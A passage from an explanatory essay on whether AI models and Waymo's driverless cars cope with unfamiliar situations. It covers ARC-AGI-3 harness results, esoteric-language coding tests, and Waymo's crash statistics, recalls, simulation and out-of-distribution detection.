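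The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two people finished each one, but most attempts did not reach the end. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145, or 42 per cent, were finished. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried sp80 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on these games under the foundation's scoring system, and the hidden games are harder.

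Some readers of the launch paper thought it unfair to contrast "100%" for people with "below 1%" for models. *momom2's Shortform* called it "basically p-hacking", because the designers dropped games that people found too hard and then defined the human score by those who succeeded. That is a fair criticism of the headline figures, but the best model at release scored 0.50 per cent on the hidden games, and ordinary people would have scored far higher under any reasonable way of counting.

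### From half a per cent to 99.9

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two results came from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations so they still fit in the model's context window. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

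| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrected a comparison that it and many others had published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7.

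OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

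Losing track of earlier reasoning would matter in a game whose rules the player has to discover. A person who learns on move 12 that the red block kills them still remembers it on move 13, along with any plan for avoiding it, while a model in the standard harness has that information only if it wrote a good enough note. Astra played the same hidden games in both conditions, so neither the newness of the games nor its training can explain the gap by itself. Most of Astra's shortfall at 62.7 per cent came from losing track of its earlier reasoning.

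Both scores are meaningful. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that contains no hints about the games and uses the same features as OpenAI's ordinary products, so that score is the better guide to how a deployed product would cope with a strange game. The 62.7 per cent score measures how well Astra solves the games while deciding for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

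Harnesses built specially for these games carry over unreliably to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0 in another. The foundation concludes that such designs do not carry over to unseen games, although neither of these two games was among the original three. The harness therefore did help on one game it was not designed around. One entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition also found that checks on the public games were a poor guide to the score on the hidden ones.

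In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, using about half as many actions as people on average. It kept notes on objects and plans in its own shorthand. In another harness, which let it write and run programs, it began tu93 with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added one for combat and one for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they won.

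The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Eighty problems in Whitespace

While ARC uses newly invented games, Sharma and Chopra tested models on existing programming languages that have manuals but that hardly anyone uses. They wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and asked five models to solve each one in five "esoteric" languages, which people designed as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a strip of memory and changing the numbers on it. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play.

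The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for the problem. The researchers also tried giving the models solved examples, and letting them see the results of running their code and try again up to five times. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems.

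| Language | Projects with its tag on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Best score by any model with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of 80 problems in Befunge-98 when it could see how its programs ran. Without that feedback, no model solved anything above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Giving models three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models lack basic familiarity with the languages, and that clever prompting can't make up for it. On this view, a model that had learned to program in general should be able to use an unfamiliar language after reading its manual.

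The weak point is that the languages are hard as well as rare, as the paper acknowledges, and were designed to be hard. A good Python programmer with a Whitespace manual and no tools would also struggle to write a long program without a single wrong tab. The results suggest that rarity doesn't fully explain the models' performance. Befunge-98 has fewer public projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, yet the models did best in it. Separating the effects of rarity and difficulty would require a language as unfamiliar as Whitespace but about as easy to write as Python, or scores from human programmers using these languages for the first time.

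The age of the models matters too. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the models that scored 0.20 and 0.40 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and six months later a newer model had almost completed that test. The results on esoteric languages show a large gap for models of early 2026, but its size may well have changed since.

### Apple's towers

An earlier dispute shows that a test can appear to reveal a failure of reasoning when the failure is partly due to something else. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models of the time on puzzles of increasing size. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They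 also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. Even giving them the solution method didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen soon replied in a short comment, begun half as a joke, with an AI model as co-author. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves. The models had to write out every move, which can take more text than a model can produce. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write it. He also noticed that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution, and that the Apple team had marked the models as failing when they didn't solve them.

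The complaint about impossible puzzles was right. The complaint about output limits was right for the largest towers, but the models were already failing at around ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves and is well within the limit. So the models did fail at long, repetitive work. We learn little about novelty from this, though, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science. Another finding is more relevant to novelty but got less attention. One model could make about a hundred correct moves with the tower but only a handful in a river crossing that needed far fewer, and the Apple team suggested that larger river crossings were rare in its training data. The models in that study are several generations old, so their scores don't show the limits of such systems today.

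### Problems without known answers

The solution to a problem that nobody has solved can't be in the training data. FrontierMath Erdős uses open questions in the tradition of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems. In a September 2026 run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 out of 68.

It isn't clear whether 2 in 68, or 3 per cent, is a poor result, since human mathematicians had not solved these problems either and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. Open problems mix newness with difficulty even more than the esoteric languages do. A model can't solve one by copying a finished answer, but it could still combine known methods that happen to suit the problem, which is also how mathematicians solve many of them.

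A fixed list of tasks has a great advantage over a company's announcements because it records failures. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, repeats Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That is impressive if true, but nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems Anthropic tried.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work where even success is hard to define. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from AI papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, and produced two results. The papers' original authors judged the work and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

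There are only two cases, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the pattern is consistent with Karpathy's view that models advance fastest where an automatic check exists. A computer can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether an experiment answers an interesting question takes judgement.

### Real adaptability, or practice near the test?

These results may show that current models can handle much that is new to them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize takes roughly this view in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where he calls the model a meaningful step change in its ability to "navigate and solve novel environments". Another possibility is that developers see which tests people care about and train models on similar tasks, so a new format looks impossible at first and easy a few months later. Marcus would expect this, since he holds that such systems succeed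 on problems similar to their training examples and fail on very different ones.

The ARC-AGI-2 results fit the second reading fairly well. Scores rose quickly once the format was public, developers could easily generate practice material, and at least one model had learned the colour code. If those puzzles had taught the models to work out unfamiliar rules in general, the models would probably also have scored higher than half a per cent when ARC-AGI-3 appeared.

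That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the harness removed much of the memory of the models that failed in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) also describes five games that match the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the generation that had scored 0.40 per cent on the originals. The translation was inexact, and five games from the easy public set are a small sample. But the result suggests that discovering unfamiliar rules was not Gemini's main obstacle, and that spatial reasoning or the way it received the game may have been.

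In another example, reported by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game was released after the model's training data ends, so the model could not have memorised solutions. But the game is not very novel, because it is a sequel to one that has been discussed extensively online.

Robot control may be a better example of a model coping with new tasks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This is a striking transfer of skill if robot practice played no part. However, only Anthropic knows what the training contained, and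 a model with no explicit training on a task could still have been trained on a lot of related material.

For ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games support the first reading, because they use mechanics that the public ones lack and Astra solved nearly all of them. Someone could still have trained Astra on a huge number of invented games with the same grid, keys and levels. It might then need few actions, as would a person who had spent ten years on such games. Counting actions can't rule this out, because the count starts when the game starts, while "experience" in Chollet's formula includes everything the system practised beforehand.

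The two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly true. Practice on a million varied games might well produce an ability to learn the next game, much as training the modular adder on some sums produced a method that worked for the others. The force of the objection about new situations depends on how far that ability extends. ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

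Developers could narrow this down most directly by letting an outside auditor search their training data for material made to resemble a test. They could also train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes invented puzzle games, and publish both scores. This would be expensive at full size but feasible with smaller models.

A cheaper experiment would be to test older models on the hidden games with a harness that keeps their reasoning. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out before ARC-AGI-3, when only a few preview games were public. If they did much better with this harness, practice with the format could not explain most of the improvement. If they stayed near zero, something in later models' training made the difference, though this result alone wouldn't show whether that training improved general ability or gave practice with similar games.

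The best test would meet Chollet's demand exactly. After the models were finished, a group with no ties to their developers would design several tasks in formats that nobody has published, measure how well ordinary people do the first time they see them, and run each model once with its normal memory and tools. If the models do about as well as people on that run, they can adapt to new tasks of that kind. If they do badly and then catch up after the tasks are published, the developers are doing much of the adapting for them.

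## What happens when driverless cars meet the unexpected?

On public roads, learned systems meet situations that no test designer chose, often with people nearby. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and has since expanded to many more American cities. The cars do all the driving, with nobody in the driver's seat, but only under conditions Waymo has approved, such as particular areas and kinds of weather. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. A Level 5 car, which could drive itself under all conditions, does not exist yet.

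### Learned, written and mapped parts

Learning is only one possible cause of a driverless car's mistake. Waymo's researchers have published work on neural networks that recognise objects and predict where other road users will go. But Waymo's cars also rely on detailed maps, its staff decide where and in what weather the cars may drive, and remote workers respond when a car signals for help.

Waymo often doesn't explain publicly how its cars came to behave in a particular way. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company designed its cars to treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Engineers may have written a rule for this, trained the cars to do it, or both.

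Recall reports don't settle the question either. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means changing the software or the limits on where the cars drive. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its 2026 reports on flooded roads and construction zones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the failures came from learning, though they can sometimes work out whether a car failed to recognise something, recognised it but responded badly, or waited too long for help.

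### Fifty million driverless miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has independently estimated how often Waymo's cars crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities and years.

The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while the automation was off, and two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried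 expensive sensors and a company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

The comparison used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for human drivers. It excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the period studied. It covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and 222 billion driven by people.

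| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
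| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes per mile was 81 per cent lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes. The Austin figure, from the IIHS summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), means very little because Waymo had only 2 crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

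The published reduction changes little after accounting for where the cars drove. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while people's miles were spread differently. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes instead of 64, so the reduction is 67 per cent.

In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be chance. This doesn't support the common suspicion that robotaxis brake oddly and get hit from behind. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but that figure rests on only two crashes.

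The injury figure needs more caution than the overall one, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to hurt. Deaths are too rare to compare. Human drivers in the study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so they would be expected to have roughly one over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, which could easily be luck. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* repeats Waymo's claim of 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study caused serious injuries, which is too few to check the claim.

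Teoh and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Their human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they show how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could. The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

Still, I find the evidence fairly convincing that Waymo's cars crash less often than average drivers on ordinary city streets. Earlier studies with different methods reached similar results. But a crash rate is an average over all the situations the cars met, so, like the digit reader's test score, it may hide bad performance in rare cases. It also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as when a car stops in a junction and holds up an ambulance.

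### When the traffic lights went dark

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went out along major roads, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's cars already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that going ahead was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and it says they worked in smaller power cuts.

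That Saturday, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation in a short time that some had to wait for answers. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes vehicles that appeared to have stopped in junctions and active traffic lanes, with some robotaxis blocking others. Waymo concedes that the delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

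A system like this can work well for years and then suddenly jam when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer ten requests a minute. Waits stay short if nine arrive each minute, but if 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's account doesn't give the real ones. In the real event, the waiting cars stood in the road, where they could obstruct other robotaxis and perhaps cause more requests.

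Before Waymo published its account, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested three possible explanations. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected everything the remote workers recommended. He also suspected that the queue of requests was poorly managed, having seen the industry struggle when it receives more requests than it can answer. Waymo's explanation fits the last of these best, though the company didn't say in what order it answered requests or whether communications also failed.

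The situation was not very new for any single car. A dark traffic light is a familiar problem with a known rule, and Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". The new problem, at least at this scale, was that so many cars needed the same help at once. Testing one car at one dark signal, however often, would not have revealed it.

The failure also seems to have come more from the precaution itself than from learning. The precaution became a problem once requests for help outnumbered the people available to answer them, much as Turing had warned that stopping at a broken traffic light might. Smith says a car arguably shouldn't count as Level 4 if it waits for help by pausing in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. Level 3 might describe it better, since a Level 3 car can drive itself under some conditions but needs a person ready to take over when it asks.

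After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests in the next power cut, but it won't necessarily help if some other event makes hundreds of cars send them at once.

### Fireworks in the road

Seven months later, Waymo's cars ran into trouble during a scheduled event. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks, and many then tried to leave at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them away.

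SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays a newspaper account of a line of robotaxis that waited behind a disabled car instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and passed the cars one by one. Waiting behind a stopped car is right in nearly every traffic jam, but not when that car is never going to move, and at first the two situations look the same. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, which human drivers also had to cope with that night.

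The same evening, two of Waymo's cars drove into lit fireworks. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* describes a video by passenger Rose Peterson in which sparks flash around her car as it turns left through a junction. The car tipped over the firework, which then shot projectiles at cars, homes and people on the pavement. Elsewhere in the city, an empty Waymo caught fire after driving into a firework. Waymo reported no injuries in either incident.

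Cars rarely meet a lit firework in the middle of a junction, but San Franciscans set off illegal fireworks every Fourth of July, so engineers could have prepared for it. For the cars, it may have been a new combination of familiar parts, or something that appeared too little in their training. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what that training contained. It's also unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the fireworks or recognised them and drove on anyway.

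Marcus's proposed general rule against running into big things would not have helped, because a firework is small. The relevant knowledge is that something throwing sparks can set a car alight or go off in the wrong direction, and people learn that away from the road. However, the news reports don't include the number of human drivers who ran over fireworks that night, so we can't tell from them whether people did better.

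### What counts as an edge case

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of such cars interfering with police officers and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Engineers use the term "edge case" for a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what they designed a system for. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

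Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that the letter was clearly aimed at Waymo, which declined to comment, and that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue. The letter gives neither the number of incidents nor a rate per mile, so we can't tell from it whether driverless cars obstruct emergency workers more often than people do. Morrison notes that people who obstruct emergency workers can face fines or even jail.

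He is surely right that these scenes are not rare, since most drivers occasionally have to make way for an ambulance or pass a crash. Even a much rarer event can become routine for a company with thousands of cars.

Suppose something happens once every 10 million miles of driving. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, would meet it about once every 770 years, and would have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting it in fifty years of driving. For a fleet, the expected number of encounters per year is its yearly mileage divided by 10 million.

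| Who is driving | Miles a year | How often the event comes up |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13,000 | Once in about 770 years |
| Waymo's driverless cars in 2024 | 40 million | About 4 times a year |
| A fleet of 4,000 cars, if each drives 50,000 miles a year | 200 million | About 20 times a year |

The first fleet figure is based on Waymo's published mileage for the four cities in the IIHS study. The second is an illustration, but its number of cars is realistic, since Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000, according to Entrepreneur.

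The event is no more likely per mile for a fleet than for people. About 15,000 people would drive the same 200 million miles in a year, and together they would also meet it about 20 times. But they would be separate drivers, and most would never hear about the others' experiences. The fleet's cars share software, so they may make the same mistake, but one company can also collect all 20 cases and use them to improve every car.

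The average of 20 a year also doesn't show when the encounters happen. If they are independent, two will seldom coincide, and a few remote workers could handle them. But a power cut, a flood or a public holiday can bring hundreds within a few hours. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in one day, so the company had to prepare for the worst day as well as the yearly total.

A situation that arises once in 10 million miles therefore still belongs in training and testing. It is hard to learn, because even a company that records every mile will have few examples. Engineers can create more in simulation or on a test track, but only for situations they have thought of.

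### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, states that the car detected potentially impassable water "and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because they might slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

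The car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Flooding is also a well-known danger on the roads. The car may have had too few examples of deep water, or its software may have given too little weight to the chance that the water was impassable. In its report, Waymo doesn't say which, or whether a learned or a written part of the software made the decision.

On the day of the incident, Waymo added weather-related controls and changed the maps to restrict where and when the cars could drive. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but no better at handling one. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix. That month, it also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

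People make this mistake too, and it often kills them. The US National Weather Service cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention finding that more than half of flood-related drownings occur when someone drives into hazardous floodwater. The Weather Service warns that 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars, and for years it has run a campaign called "Turn Around Don't Drown". Drivers need the warning because it is hard to judge from behind the wheel how deep the water is or whether the road underneath is still there.

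These figures suggest that driving into floods is a weakness people share with machines. They don't show that Waymo's cars avoid floods as well as people do. That comparison would require knowing how often each turns back at a flooded road, and drowning statistics leave out everyone who turned back safely.

### Closed lanes

The problems with construction zones lasted longer. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of Waymo's cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The closures were planned in advance, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational fixes in place.

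On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may not have recognised the construction zones, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Training on more pictures of cones and signs might help with the first problem, but it would do little for a car that recognises the cones and drives between them because something else looks more dangerous.

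Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Choosing that weight is like deciding how much a wrong first digit in a postcode should count. The car may drive into a hazard that engineers give too little weight, but giving it too much may make the car brake or swerve in a way that creates another danger.

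Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. But the problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries on Route 101, and it also restricted its freeway driving elsewhere.

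Construction zones are common on freeways, and their importance to Waymo was obvious after May. But cones, signs, vehicles and workers are arranged differently in each zone. The November incidents therefore suggest that the repair did not generalise well enough to new layouts, though the public reports don't rule out a fault in the maps or in how the car's software chose between possible actions. We also can't tell how much the June software reduced the problem without knowing how many construction zones the cars handled correctly.

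On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, is a weaker source but gives more detail. In its account, the officer had waved the car to a stop, then passing traffic blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle.

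Waymo's cars made a similar mistake around school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. In a December 2025 recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped, or began to stop, and then moved on too early. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

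In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The cars often responded correctly at first to the school buses, and apparently to the traffic officer, so a test that checked only whether a car stopped would have passed them.

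## What can be done about situations outside the training?

Waymo responded to the failures of 2026 with new software, revised maps and limits on where its cars could drive. Engineers who build other learned systems have similar choices. They can train on a wider range of situations, build a detector for unfamiliar ones, hand the decision to a person or a fixed fallback, or let the system keep learning while in use.

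### An elephant in the simulator

The most direct remedy is to add the new situation to the training. A small change to the training can be enough. In the CoinRun game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels made the agent far more likely to go for it. Examples can be harder to get for driving, because a fleet may drive for years before one of its cars encounters a tornado.

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates such events. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo's engineers trained it further to produce the camera images and lidar readings that the car's sensors would record. Lidar measures distance with laser light.

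Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can write a prompt to change the weather or generate an entire scene. They can use a layout to set the roads, the traffic signals and the positions of other road users. They can also use driving inputs to make the simulated car act differently from the real car in a recording, for example to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Waymo's published examples include an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

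Many other simulators rebuild recorded drives. Researchers at NVIDIA, who have their own generative simulator, write that such simulators are "fundamentally constrained by their initial captured data". Waymo likewise reports that the images break down when the simulated car goes too far from the real car's route.

Simulation also lets engineers choose how often an event occurs in training. If floods make up one training case in 100 instead of one in 100,000, they have a thousand times as much influence on the average error. Too many floods could do harm, though, because a car trained mainly on them may start to brake for wet roads.

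At the time of the announcement, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles without a driver and billions of simulated ones. The company gave no figures for how much the World Model had improved their driving. It showed the flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before one of its cars drove into the April flood in San Antonio (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Waymo hasn't said whether its cars had practised on simulated floods, and a cul-de-sac is different from a fast road, so the incident doesn't prove that simulation is useless for floods, but it can help only if someone generates floods like those the cars will meet.

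A person or program therefore still has to produce the case. Waymo's engineers can ask for an elephant because they have thought of elephants. A program could reach cases that nobody listed by combining roads, weather and objects at random, but only using things the simulator can depict. The World Model is also a learned system with its own training distribution. If its training videos rarely show what two feet of moving water does to a car, a simulated car may cross a flood that would carry a real one away. The simulator also provides only the situation, so engineers still have to decide what counts as a good response to an elephant.

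### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

Engineers can build a detector for unfamiliar inputs without any examples of them. Researchers call detecting such inputs out-of-distribution detection. The detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold.

The simplest score is the system's own confidence. If the digit reader's ten scores are s₀ to s₉ and the highest is s_max, its confidence is

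confidence = e^(s_max) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₉))

If the alarm goes off whenever confidence is below 90 per cent, a clear 7 passes, while a smudge whose two best scores are only 0.5 apart sets it off, because its confidence is at most 62 per cent. But confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training examples, as it did with the scanner that recorded every square twice as dark.

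A distance score measures how far an input is from the training examples. One version takes several measurements z₁, z₂ and so on of each input, usually from inside the network, and compares them with their averages μ and standard deviations σ in the training data:

distance = √[ ((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … ]

The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the digit reader's detector uses only slant, which averages 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and total darkness, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A digit from the dark scanner with a slant of 10 and a darkness of 200 has a distance of 10, so a threshold of 3 catches it. A crossed 7 with a slant of 12 and a darkness of 112 has a distance of only 1.3 and passes as ordinary. Adding a measurement of ink across the stem would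 reveal the bar.

Neither score can detect a changed rule, such as Sweden's switch to the right, if the inputs look the same.

### One real alarm in 527

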